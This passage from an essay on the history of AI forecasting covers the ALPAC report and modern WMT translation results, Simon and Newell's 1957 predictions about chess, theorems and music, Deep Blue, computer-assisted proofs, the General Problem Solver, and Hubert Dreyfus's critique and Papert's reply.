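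The committee also recommended practical help for human translators. The German armed forces' translation agency in Mannheim had a computer print a glossary of the technical terms in each text. In a test with four translators, the glossary cut translation time by about 40 per cent on average and errors by a third. Four translators are too few to measure the gain precisely. Bar-Hillel had wanted this kind of partnership between translator and machine.

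ALPAC's evidence on post-editing was weaker. The committee admitted that it found the cost hard to assess. In its own trial, editing took as long as translating from scratch, but editing was faster according to the Air Force's figures. The committee also judged demand narrowly, considering only what American users needed in English. The European Coal and Steel Community in Luxembourg was working in four official languages, and a committee there might well have found a greater need.

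More seriously, the committee judged demand at the prices of the day. One government programme offered free translations and received five times as many requests as it could meet. ALPAC dismissed this, arguing that demand for almost anything free is insatiable. That is a fair reason to doubt there was a shortage, but it also means that people would use far more translation if it were very cheap, which was the main reason to want a machine.

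None of this undermines the finding that unedited machine translation of scientific text was poor in the mid-1960s. Dostert's forecast had failed, even if "important functional areas" is read generously.

Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a few American institutions still had machine translation projects, among them the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA. Hutchins (1996) thought that an appendix to the 1966 report, John Carroll's study of how to evaluate translations, had as much impact as the report itself.

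### From written rules to language models

Researchers went on writing rules for two more decades. In the late 1980s a group at IBM began to estimate translations from existing ones, using the English and French records of the Canadian parliament. Given a French sentence *f*, their program looked for the English sentence *e* with the highest value of

P(*e*) × P(*f* | *e*).

The first factor is how probable *e* is as English, and the second is how probable *f* would be as its translation. The program estimated both from the records, so nobody had to write a rule for each word. Neural systems took over in the mid-2010s. They also learn from existing translations, but they use the whole sentence. Language models, which came next, learn mostly from ordinary text rather than translations.

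The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares translation systems every year. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports how people judged translations for 16 language pairs. For most pairs, professional translators marked the errors in each passage and scored it from 0 to 100. The organisers chose news, speech and social media texts they expected to be difficult.

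Fifteen of the pairs included a human translation. It came first alone in five, tied for first with two machines in English to Korean, and finished behind at least one machine in the other nine. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best machine, or level with the best, in 14 of the 16 pairs. The table gives the scores for some of the pairs.

| Language pair | Human translation | Best machine |
|---|---|---|
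| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |

These results are strong, but some are less reliable than others. Only one person judged the Czech to German translations, and the judges of English to Chinese often disagreed. Professionals wrote the human versions, but without the extra checking that a sworn or published translation may get. In English to Maasai, the human translation scored 9.6 and Gemini 9.8. A professional's score below 10 suggests a problem with either the translations or the judging.

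The best language models scored above older neural services such as Google Translate and DeepL on every task. *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (Dranch, 2025) reports this of language models in general, but in the results of Kocmi and colleagues, an unnamed online service outperformed Anthropic's Claude 4 at translating into Serbian and Estonian.

Human translators kept their largest lead in Icelandic, which has few speakers and so relatively little text for systems to learn from. Even the best systems had trouble with non-standard writing, specialised terms and grammatical gender. FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026) found that models in a contest on scientific texts in English and Turkish were well behind human experts at following the experts' terminology.

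According to Time's *Translation Trouble*, Bar-Hillel gave up all hope that a machine could acceptably translate a real work of literature. Scores from WMT in 2025 don't settle whether he was right. Literary texts scored highest of any kind, but the English one was an amateur story that the organisers had not selected for difficulty. Judges who count errors can also miss whether a translation keeps the author's voice.

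Companies have since replaced the models in that comparison. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) gives a language model's ranking of the 2026 entries. Human post-editing, the arrangement Bar-Hillel recommended in 1960, had the best average rank, 1.3, while human translation from scratch averaged 13.3. The ranking is weak evidence because an automatic judge may favour translations that stay close to the structure of the original. In 2025, automatic scoring put one system first in all but one language pair, but human judges then ranked it considerably lower.

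### Was Bar-Hillel's premise wrong, or only his conclusion?

Bar-Hillel was right that a translator needs knowledge the story does not contain to choose the correct meaning of "pen". Language models learn some of this knowledge from other text, in which people describe playpens, toy boxes and what fits inside what. Weaver was right that text could help, but he looked for the knowledge in the document being translated, and most of it had to come from elsewhere.

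Bar-Hillel then wrongly assumed that giving a machine this knowledge meant compiling an encyclopedia for it. The assumption was natural in 1960, when programmers wrote out what a machine was to know, although Turing had already proposed teaching a machine instead. In Bar-Hillel's own example, a person stores one fact about eight chairs and infers the rest. A finite machine that could infer facts would not need to store them all, so their endless supply was not a decisive objection. Bar-Hillel was right that nobody then knew how to build such a machine.

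His most cautious conclusion, about the foreseeable future, held for at least half a century, but his stronger ones did not. He once defined full quality as the work of an average human translator, mistakes included, and machines now meet that standard for several language pairs and many kinds of text. Translating the pen sentence would be a poor test of a current model, since the example is famous and the model was probably trained on explanations of it.

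His warning about the last few per cent has held up better. Kocmi and colleagues found that for most passages at least one system produced a nearly perfect translation, but even the best single system often did not. Bar-Hillel had also worried about specialised glossaries that nearly always give the right word, because the rare wrong word would still read sensibly and a post-editor would have no chance to catch it. A reader who saw "onion/bow" could at least tell that the machine had not chosen between the two meanings, but has no such sign when a modern system wrongly writes "bow" in a fluent sentence.

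### Translators' work and pay

Quality scores do not measure how many translators have work or what they earn. In 1965 the physicist R. T. Beyer edited some machine output and found that it took him at least as long as translating from scratch. He joked that he did not yet need to throw a monkey wrench into the machinery to save his job, and at the prices ALPAC found, the machines did not threaten it.

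In the committee's own trial, translators took as long to post-edit machine output as to translate, yet they said they would post-edit for less per word. Machine translation could therefore lower their pay even if it saved no time.

Whether editing machine output pays a translator better than translating depends on how fast she edits. In an invented example, a translator charges 10 cents a word and translates 500 words an hour, so she earns $50 an hour. An agency then offers her 6 cents a word to edit machine output. She earns $60 an hour if she can edit 1,000 words in that time, but only $30 if she edits no faster than she translates.

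The faster speed is better for her hourly pay, but it halves the hours each text takes, so total hours stay level only if customers order twice as much edited translation. They may well want more at the lower price, but some who used to pay for a translator will now find the unedited output good enough. The total amount of translation can therefore grow while translators' paid hours shrink.

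## Chess, theorems and music: the ten-year predictions of 1957

Dostert had predicted machine translation within three to five years. Most of that time had passed when Herbert Simon, on 14 November 1957, predicted four other achievements within ten years. He was speaking at a banquet in Pittsburgh for the Operations Research Society of America, whose members used mathematics to help organisations plan things such as production. Simon and Newell (1958) presented the talk as joint work in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, with a joking reference to the line in Genesis about one man's voice and another man's hands.

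They predicted that by late 1967 a digital computer would:

- "be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition"
- "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem"
- "write music that will be accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value"

The fourth prediction was that most psychological theories would be computer programs or general descriptions of such programs. Sullivan's (1997) mailing-list post *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* gives the exact wording.

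The economics blog Conversable Economist reprints much of the talk. Simon told his audience that their methods worked on well-structured problems, which can be stated in numbers and solved by a known procedure. Most of an executive's decisions aren't like that. Some involve words rather than numbers, such as drafting a sick-leave policy. Others, such as judging the quality of a school system, have vague goals. And for most practical problems, nobody has a workable procedure that is sure to find the answer. Simon claimed that computers could now begin to solve such problems as people do, by heuristic search.

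Simon warned that there were still very few examples. One program learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. Another designed small standard electric motors for a manufacturer from the customer's specification. One played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several could play rudimentary chess. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed music. The example Simon knew best was the Logic Theorist, which he had written with Newell and Shaw.

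### The Logic Theorist

The program looked for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, the work in which Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead tried to derive mathematics from logic. It started with five axioms and a few rules for getting new statements from old ones.

One of its theorems says that if p implies not-p, then not-p is true. A proof takes two steps:

1. Take the axiom "if A or A, then A" and put "not-p" in place of A. This gives "if not-p or not-p, then not-p".
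2. *Principia* defines "p implies q" as "not-p or q". So "not-p or not-p" is another way of writing "p implies not-p", and replacing it gives the theorem.

Checking these steps is easy, but choosing the right axiom and the right substitution from all those available is hard. When no single substitution worked, the Logic Theorist looked for a simpler statement from which the theorem would follow, and tried to prove that instead.

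The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*, according to Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children*. For theorem 2.85, it found a more elegant proof than theirs. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote up this proof with the program as a co-author, but the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* would not publish it. Man Without Qualities' *Principia Mathematica* (2010) quotes Russell's reply to Simon: "I am delighted to know that Principia Mathematica can now be done by machinery." Russell added that he wished he and Whitehead had known this before they spent ten years doing it by hand.

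History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program* says the team showed that the Logic Theorist could prove theorems as well as a talented mathematician. That greatly overstates the result. All 38 theorems it proved were already known, and they came from the simplest part of logic, where a fixed procedure can settle any statement. In 1958 the logician Hao Wang programmed such a procedure, and it proved all of the book's theorems of this kind, more than 200, in a few minutes of computing. The problem was therefore already well structured in Simon's sense. The Logic Theorist was good evidence that a program could find proofs without a guaranteed method, but it gave little reason to expect important new proofs soon.

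### Why chess looked like a test of intellect

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) wrote that a chess program might have no practical importance. He hoped it would help solve more significant problems, and listed eight kinds of machine that might follow, including ones to translate languages, orchestrate a melody, make logical deductions and take simplified military decisions. He believed all of these were possible "in the immediate future".

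Chess suited him because its rules and goal are exact, it is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult, and its separate squares and moves fit a digital computer. People also generally thought that skilful chess required thinking, so a program that played well would force them either to admit that machines could think or to narrow their definition of thinking.

In a 1983 passage quoted by Muehlhauser, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck recalled that many early researchers believed whoever got to the essence of great chess would have reached "the core of human intellectual behavior". These researchers thought a few principles governed all intelligent behaviour, so they could find the principles in chess as easily as anywhere else and then apply them to other work. Feigenbaum and McCorduck noted the obvious counter-evidence that many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional and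 many brilliant people play mediocre chess.

From the mid-1960s researchers called chess the "drosophila" of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study. Ensmenger's *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* explains that chess and the fruit fly are both familiar and fairly simple, and that researchers hoped to learn from them about more complex systems.

### How fast the search grows

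Shannon's method begins with a formula for judging a position. A queen counts 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, with small corrections for factors such as weak pawns and the number of moves available. The program looks ahead, scores the positions it reaches, and works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move. If White has three moves, and Black's best replies to them lead to scores of +1, −7 and −6 for White, White chooses the move that leads to +1.

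The difficulty is the exponential growth that Minsky described. *Computer Chess and Search* (Marsland, 1991) gives an average of about 35 legal moves per position, so looking one move ahead for each side means examining 35 × 35 = 1,225 positions.

A program can skip many of these positions without changing its answer. Suppose it has already found a move for White that keeps the game level. It turns to a second move, and the first black reply it tries wins a knight for nothing. It can drop the second move, because the other 34 replies could not make that move look any better. This is called pruning, and it saves the most when the program happens to examine the best moves first. In that case, the program examines 2 × 35^(*d*/2) − 1 positions to look *d* single moves ahead, where *d* is even.

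| Single moves ahead, counting both sides | Positions without pruning | Fewest possible with pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 85,749 |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3 million |
| 12 | 3.4 × 10¹⁸ | 3.7 billion |

Pruning roughly doubles the depth a program can reach, but the work still grows exponentially with depth. Even in the ideal case, looking one move further ahead for each side takes 35 times as much work. If computers double in speed every two years, they become 32 times faster in a decade. Ten years of better hardware therefore let a program look about one move further ahead for each side.

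This gives a rough check on the ten-year prediction. A program built at Los Alamos in 1956 looked two moves ahead for each side, and the machine that beat the world champion looked about six. At one move per decade, adding the other four would take forty years, until 1996. The estimate is close partly by luck, because the Los Alamos program did no pruning and the later machine used specially built chips. But Simon could have made a similar estimate in 1957 if he had known how many moves ahead a program had to look.

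A human master examines few moves. *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) described a program meant to choose its moves in a more human way, without searching every possibility. If it could cut 35 possible moves to two or three good ones at each turn, the search would grow far more slowly, though the program might sometimes discard the best move.

### From the deadline to Deep Blue

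When the ten years ended in 1967, the best chess program was Mac Hack Six, from MIT. Marsland says it was better than all earlier programs and most casual players, but it was still far below the level of a world champion.

Programs kept improving, mostly by searching deeper. In 1980 Belle, a machine with special chess hardware, convincingly beat Chaos in a play-off for the computer championship. Chaos was one of the last programs to search only a few promising moves. Marsland took the result as perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search more than makes up for a lack of chess knowledge. He added that almost every method proposed by reputable AI experts had failed.

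At a panel in 1984, experts still disagreed about when a computer would become the unassailed expert at chess. Monty Newborn expected it in five years, while Tony Scherzer and Bob Hyatt, who came closest, said about the end of the century. Ken Thompson, one of Belle's builders, called it inevitable but gave no date, and Marsland said "never, or not until the limits on human skill are known".

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. The prediction had come true about thirty years late. Sullivan points out that no major chess organisation had put its title at stake, but this seems a minor objection, since nearly everyone regarded Kasparov as the best player in the world. The result still surprised people in the field. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admits that after Kasparov beat Deep Blue in their first match in 1996, he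 told his AI class that computers would need many more years to win.

Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, describe how their machine worked. It had 30 ordinary processors and 480 chess chips. One processor searched the first few moves and passed the resulting positions to the others, which searched a little further and left the last few moves to the chips. In the 1997 match the machine averaged 126 million positions a second in its longer searches, so a three-minute search would cover about 23 billion. Such a search looked at least 12 single moves ahead on average. Without pruning, the same number of positions would not be enough to search every line even seven moves deep. The machine also followed some lines much further, especially where one side had only one or two sensible replies.

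The chips scored positions on more than 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king. After Deep Blue's defeat in 1996, Campbell and colleagues decided that the search was good enough and spent most of their time on the scoring, with the grandmaster Joel Benjamin as a consultant. So people supplied much of Deep Blue's chess knowledge. They had fixed the list of features in the hardware, so adding another required making a new chip.

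Deep Blue left open whether a machine could learn to judge positions for itself. Hans Berliner, a chess master who became a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, wrongly thought in 2001 that after the success of brute force nobody would try to build a program that played in the human style. In 2017 the company DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which was given only the rules and learned by playing against itself. It beat the leading conventional program, though it examined only tens of thousands of positions a second and its opponent examined tens of millions. AlphaZero also learned go and the Japanese game shogi by the same method, so the method was more general than Deep Blue, but only across games with exact rules and a clear winner.

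### What counts as a machine's theorem

The second prediction is harder to judge because the theorem had to be new and important, and the computer had to both discover and prove it. The closest candidate before the deadline was a small result about lattices, a kind of algebraic structure, which a program proved in 1966 with human guidance. The result was new, but few mathematicians would have called it important.

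The four-colour theorem is the important result that four colours are enough for any flat map, with no two neighbouring countries the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it at the University of Illinois in 1976. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 pieces of map, and a computer then did much of the checking, which was too long for a person to repeat by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that a proof nobody can read through is not a proof in the traditional sense. A simpler objection to counting it towards Simon's prediction is that people came up with both the question and the plan.

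The 1996 proof of the Robbins conjecture fits the prediction better. In the 1930s the mathematician Herbert Robbins asked whether three particular equations were enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". According to an Argonne National Laboratory press release quoted by Sullivan, some of the century's great mathematicians had worked on the question. William McCune wrote a program at Argonne that proved the equations were enough. People had already shown that proving any one of several statements would settle the question, and the program proved one of them.

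Sullivan considered this the closest match he could think of, but noted that the program had not "discovered" the theorem, since Robbins had posed it. That seems too strict, because Andrew Wiles gets full credit for proving Fermat's Last Theorem, although Fermat stated it. The theorem's importance is more doubtful, because little else in mathematics depended on the answer. On a generous reading, the second prediction also came true about thirty years late.

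More recent results go further, although some are very new.

| Result | What the computer contributed | Independently verified? |
|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem, 1976 | Checking of cases that people had drawn up | Yes. In 2005 another program checked a fully formal proof |
| Robbins conjecture, 1996 | The proof | Yes. Mathematicians have reworked it by hand |
| Multiplying 4 × 4 matrices, 2025 | A method with 48 multiplications | Yes. Anyone can multiply it out |
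| OpenAI's manuscripts, October 2026 | 722 papers with claimed proofs | Only in part |

The result on matrices, which are tables of numbers, came from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to propose programs and an automatic test to select the best. The best earlier method of this kind, from 1969, needed 49 multiplications.

OpenAI's claims are much larger. On 6 October 2026 it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it had also used for a claim in September about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. The Next Web reported that the manuscripts include a result on the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers, and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Such a check is strong evidence, but a person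 still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. If mathematicians confirm just a few of the major results, a computer will have done what Simon predicted, even on a strict reading.

FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems from the research group Epoch AI, tests mathematical ability but not the discovery of new theorems, because the people who wrote the problems already know the answers. The best score on its hardest tier was about 5 per cent in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had corrected the problems and reduced their number from 50 to 43, but the corrections alone could hardly explain such a large rise.

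### Music and the critics

Simon's only evidence of musical value was second-hand. He believed that the ILLIAC computer used the counterpoint of Palestrina, a sixteenth-century composer. Textbooks reduce Palestrina's style to rules about which notes may sound together and which may follow one another, so a computer can pick notes at random and reject those that break the rules. Simon said that "a competent judge", whom he did not name, had told him that the result was aesthetically interesting, which is much weaker than the "considerable aesthetic value" in the prediction.

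There is also little later evidence about critics. In 1991 Marsland expected computers to make major contributions to music and writing, and said some people would argue they already had, but he did not name a piece or a critic. When Sullivan reviewed the predictions in 1997, he could not name anything that fulfilled the one about music and asked the other readers of the list for help.

Tests on listeners are easier to find. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon heard a piece by Bach, an imitation by a professor there, and an imitation by a program that the composer David Cope had written. Most of the audience took the program's piece for Bach's and thought the professor's was the computer's. Their mistake shows that the program could imitate a style convincingly. But the program recombined patterns from Bach's own music, so a critic might reasonably give Bach most of the credit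 for the music's value.

In a fair test of the music prediction, critics would judge new pieces without knowing who or what had written them, then be told and asked whether they had changed their minds. The testers would also have to decide how many critics must agree. Simon and Newell specified none of this, so although the prediction had certainly not come true by 1967, nobody can give a year in which it did, as one can for chess.

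### Bellman's objection and Simon's defence

The mathematician Richard Bellman complained to the journal that had published the talk. In *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, Simon and Newell (1958) wrote that he considered the predictions "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist", and answered the three charges in turn. By the end of 1967, at least the predictions about chess, theorems and music had proved incorrect, as Bellman had said.

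Berliner's objection was more specific, and it was a better kind of argument because it compared what the program could do with what a champion does. In an obituary of Simon, reprinted on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, Berliner recalled laughing at the chess prediction. He had read about the program behind it and saw nothing like the play needed even at master level. The program had never played a tournament game, and it showed serious weaknesses against people billed as champions of various kinds.

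When Berliner raised the prediction with Simon in later years, Simon always said that such forecasts were important because they motivated the field to pursue certain goals. He would point to Leonardo da Vinci's drawings of human flight. Simon was defending the predictions as useful rather than accurate, and the comparison is weak because Leonardo's drawings had no ten-year deadline.

Still, the goal attracted people. Simon encouraged Berliner to visit Carnegie Mellon, where Berliner became a graduate student and worked on chess. The team that built Deep Blue also began its work there. Berliner thought that without people like Simon, probably nobody would have tried. But in 1957 Simon was addressing people who advised managers. An adviser who took his dates literally would have wrongly planned for computers to take over executives' decisions by the late 1960s.

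### Paid work, and why skill at chess did not spread

Deep Blue's victory put hardly anyone out of work, and the project created some work for Benjamin. People pay to watch other people play chess even though machines play better, just as they pay to watch sprinters even though motorcycles are faster.

Proving theorems is closer to a job, but mathematicians also teach, choose which questions to study and explain the answers. The Robbins proof replaced none of that other work. A system that could produce hundreds of correct papers might affect the hiring of mathematicians, because universities choose researchers largely for their proofs. OpenAI's manuscripts are too recent to have had such an effect.

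Music is different again, because a machine can take paid work long before critics admire its compositions. A company that needs thirty seconds of background music for an advertisement wants something suitable and cheap. Simon and Newell's prediction set a standard well above what much paid composing requires, so its failure in 1967 did not guarantee that composers' work would be safe later.

Of the examples in the 1957 talk, the program that designed electric motors was the most directly connected to employment, because it did a task that a manufacturer would otherwise have paid an engineer to do. Simon mentioned it in half a sentence and made no prediction about it.

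His three kinds of ill-structured problem also help to explain why success at chess did not bring general ability. Like an executive's problems, chess involves symbols rather than numbers and has no practical procedure for finding the perfect move. But the rules of chess define exactly what counts as a win, while an executive drafting a sick-leave policy has to decide what a good policy would be, and may find out years later that it was a bad one. Chess players can also see the whole position and have only a few dozen moves to choose from at a time. Shannon chose chess partly because it was so sharply defined, and this allowed Deep Blue's builders to put a chessboard and thousands of facts about chess into a chip that was useless for anything else.

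Marsland had asked how anyone could trust computers with complex decisions if they could not solve even a problem in which everything is known. Failure at chess would have been a bad sign for harder problems, but success did not mean that computers could solve them too.

In a 1997 review quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, McCarthy complained that chess might have taught researchers more if they had cared less about winning. He cited Barbara Liskov's work on what chess books teach about endings. She found that they teach something more like a way to compare two positions and see whether one is an improvement, rather than a complete procedure for winning. People constantly make such comparisons in fields where nobody can search 23 billion possibilities, and McCarthy thought that AI would need them too.

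## Modelling human thought by computer, and Dreyfus's objection

Simon's fourth prediction of 1957 was about scientists rather than machines. He predicted that within ten years most psychological theories would be computer programs or general descriptions of them. He and Newell were already trying to write such theories through cognitive simulation, in which a program solves problems by the same steps as a person and so serves as a theory of how the person thinks.

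They also had a practical reason. If thinking consists of definite steps, anyone who discovers the steps can give them to a machine. Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, argued that human thinking is information processing in the nervous system, that science can explain this processing completely, and that a computer can carry out any completely explained process. Nobody had yet explained much of human thinking, but according to a 1994 history of the field that Muehlhauser quotes, most of the earliest researchers expected to overcome this ignorance within years.

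Other researchers saw no need to study people. Understanding human thought was one possible route to a thinking machine, but nobody had shown that it was the only one. Hao Wang's program had outperformed the Logic Theorist without working like a human mathematician, and Arthur Samuel's checkers program only had to win games.

### The General Problem Solver

Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) wrote that a program, to count as a psychological theory, should predict which problems in a series a person will solve and the relative time each will take. Simon and Newell added in *Human Problem Solving*, their review of the theory as of 1970, that correct predictions are not enough. Anyone who has seen the trick can predict that a rabbit will come out of the magician's hat, but explaining it requires saying how the rabbit got there.

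As a model of human thought, the Logic Theorist was only a start. It found its harder proofs by searching about 50 branches, whereas an exhaustive search would have had to examine a number of possibilities hundreds of digits long. People also search selectively, but they don't follow the same steps as the program, and Simon and Newell admitted that they had little evidence that it explained human thinking.

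Newell, Shaw and Simon then wrote the General Problem Solver (GPS), which was running by 1959. It works from a starting state, a goal state and a set of operators, the permitted ways of changing one state into another. GPS compares the current state with the goal, finds a difference, and looks up an operator that reduces differences of that kind. It applies the operator and compares again. This method is called means-ends analysis.

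In a logic problem of the kind GPS solved, the starting state might be "The shop is open, and if Pat is not in, then Quinn is", and the goal "Quinn or Pat is in, and the shop is open". The two sentences mean the same, but the program has to turn the first into the second by the permitted rules.

| Current state | Difference from the goal | Operator that reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| R and (if not P, then Q) | R is on the wrong side | Change "A and B" to "B and A" |
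| (if not P, then Q) and R | "If … then" instead of "or" | Change "if not A, then B" to "A or B" |
| (P or Q) and R | P and Q are in the wrong order | Change "A or B" to "B or A" |
| (Q or P) and R | None | |

Often the most useful operator can't be applied to the current state. GPS then sets a new goal of reaching a state where it can be. Similarly, a traveller who decides to cross the country by train but isn't at the station must first solve the smaller problem of getting there.

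### Comparing the program with people

To find out whether people work like this, Newell and Simon asked them to think aloud while solving logic problems with twelve permitted rules. They compared each transcript with a trace, the computer's printed record of its steps. In their best-known comparison, from 1961, they claimed a complete explanation of one person's behaviour on the task "with five exceptions of varying degrees of seriousness".

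Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, examined two of the mismatches between the person and GPS. The first involved a rule that allows "A and B" to be reduced to either A or B. The person considered both possibilities together, while GPS considered them one at a time. Newell and Simon suggested that the person might have done the same silently and reported the two results together. In the second mismatch, which was harder to explain away, the person realised that he had applied a rule to the whole expression instead of only the left-hand side, and he went back to correct this. GPS could not go back to correct a step. Newell and Simon accepted that the person was using some mechanism that GPS lacked, and proposed giving the program "a little continuous hindsight".

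Dreyfus compared this to a law of falling bodies that holds for all but five objects. That standard is too strict, since no theory in psychology accounts for everything a person says and does, and five mismatches might be a good result. His better criticism was that the researchers had adjusted the program to match the transcript. An adjusted program is bound to fit that transcript better, so a fair test would need a new transcript from someone else.

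The problems were also narrow. Besides logic, GPS solved puzzles such as getting missionaries and cannibals across a river in a small boat without the cannibals outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. People gave the program an exact starting state, an exact goal and a complete list of operators, none of which an executive has when drafting a sick-leave policy. The method of having people think aloud also works only for tasks in which they can report their steps. Nobody can say how they recognise a friend's face, so the method left out much of what a thinking machine would have to do.

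### Dreyfus's case

Hubert Dreyfus was a philosopher at MIT. According to Brey (2001), RAND hired him through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there, to evaluate Newell and Simon's research. In his report of December 1965, Dreyfus compared AI to alchemy. He wrote that the alchemists had succeeded so well in getting quicksilver out of what looked like dirt that they spent several hundred years trying to turn lead into gold.

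Dreyfus saw the same pattern of early success and later stagnation in game playing, problem solving and translation. He thought pattern recognition had stagnated without any easy early successes. Newell, Shaw and Simon announced a chess program in 1958, and in October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory in three years, but in 1963 they weren't doing so. In 1957 the linguist Erwin Reifler promised a device that would read a whole page at a glance in about two years. By 1963 Anthony Oettinger foresaw only machines that could read very uniform material, such as ordinary typescript.

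The optimists replied that the programs were at least moving in the right direction. Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus wrote that, by that definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards a flight to the moon. The climber does get closer to the moon, but he can't get there by climbing taller trees. Dreyfus thought a program that solved simple problems might be a dead end in the same way.

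He argued that people have three abilities that the programs lacked:

- **Fringe consciousness.** People take account of things they are not attending to. A chess player whom Simon quoted began, "I notice that one of his pieces is not defended". He didn't report checking every piece in turn to find it. Only after noticing the piece did he start working through moves one by one, as a program would.
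- **Telling the essential from the accidental.** Newell, Shaw and Simon had improved their logic program by having it plan with the important rules first. But they had divided the twelve rules into eight essential and four inessential ones themselves, before the program ran. Dreyfus thought this was the part of the work that needed insight.
- **Tolerance of ambiguity.** "Stand near me" may mean pressed up close, if a parent says it to a child in a crowd, or a mile away, if one scientist says it to another at a bomb test. Listeners make the phrase as precise as the situation requires and leave the rest vague.

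Dreyfus argued that a programmer who tried to supply these abilities as rules would never finish. A person betting on horses usually considers the horse's age, jockey and past performance, but now and then a different fact matters, such as the horse being allergic to goldenrod or the jockey having just quarrelled with the owner. A program that checked every fact that might matter would never place a bet, while one that checked only a short list would sometimes miss the fact that decided the race. A second program could choose which facts to check, but it would need its own way of telling which were essential, and so on without end.

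Dreyfus did not expect computers to fail at everything. He divided intelligent activities into four areas and made a forecast for each.

| Area | His examples | What he expected of digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Learning nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | Success |
| Simple formal tasks | Checkers, noughts and crosses, reading a typed page | Success |
| Complex formal tasks | Chess, go, proofs in harder mathematics | Limited success |
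| Non-formal tasks | Translating ordinary language, recognising distorted patterns, riddles | Failure |

Dreyfus concluded that the boundary of what digital computers could do "may be near". In the meantime, he wanted people and machines to share the work. In chess, for example, the player would spot the interesting part of the board and the machine would calculate the moves.

### Papert's reply and the chess match

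In January 1968 Seymour Papert, who worked with Minsky at MIT, answered Dreyfus in a long draft memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). He was angry, partly because he thought Dreyfus had in effect accused Simon of dishonesty. He separated three claims that Dreyfus tended to conflate: that computers have some limit, that AI research had stagnated, and that the limit lay only a little beyond what programs could already do.

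Papert thought Dreyfus's claim about a limit was either vague or trivial. A computer that can't consider every fact about a horse race will sometimes lose to a well-informed person, but so will another person. He accused Dreyfus of comparing machines with an imaginary person who never overlooks anything.

He answered the charge of stagnation by saying that Dreyfus had no measure of progress and relied on early experiments that had appeared in anthologies. A maturing field can also look stagnant from outside. The first aviators built and flew whole aeroplanes, but the engineers who later worked on supersonic airliners each solved one specialised problem.

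Papert's best argument against Dreyfus was that even if every failure so far had shown that a task was too much for the computer attempting it, a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might succeed. Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from what Papert called "the puny machines of the first decade".

Dreyfus wrote in a 1965 report that no chess program could play "even amateur chess". In 1967 Papert arranged for him to play Richard Greenblatt's program, Mac Hack Six, at MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with that phrase from his report as the only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965 and had made no prediction about later ones.

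His protest was fair, since one game against a philosopher is weak evidence of how well a program plays, and Papert himself called the story a debating point. But Dreyfus had also written that significant developments in complex formal tasks would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer. Papert asked whether Greenblatt's program was such a development. If Dreyfus said yes, his way of locating the boundary had failed within two years. If he said no, because the program was not a champion, then his boundary lay beyond the ability of most people, and researchers who hoped only for ordinary human ability were not deluding themselves.

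### How later readers scored Dreyfus

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *AI prediction case study 2*, describe Dreyfus as an intelligent outsider with no expertise in AI. This makes them more impressed that he foresaw that the optimism of 1965 would end, and that he was often right for the right reasons, especially about ambiguity in language. They think his main mistake was pushing his predictions to extremes, and that he also failed to foresee that researchers would develop new methods. They credit him with seeing that decent chess programs were a long way off, which is generous, because a program that could beat most casual players arrived within two years.

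Muehlhauser had expected to side with Dreyfus's critics. After reading Dreyfus's 1965 report, he judged its criticisms of 1960s AI largely correct, and he thinks he would probably have found them persuasive at the time. He admits he can't be sure, because he read the report knowing how the next fifty years had turned out. He also found that few AI researchers answered Dreyfus, and that those who did often misrepresented him.

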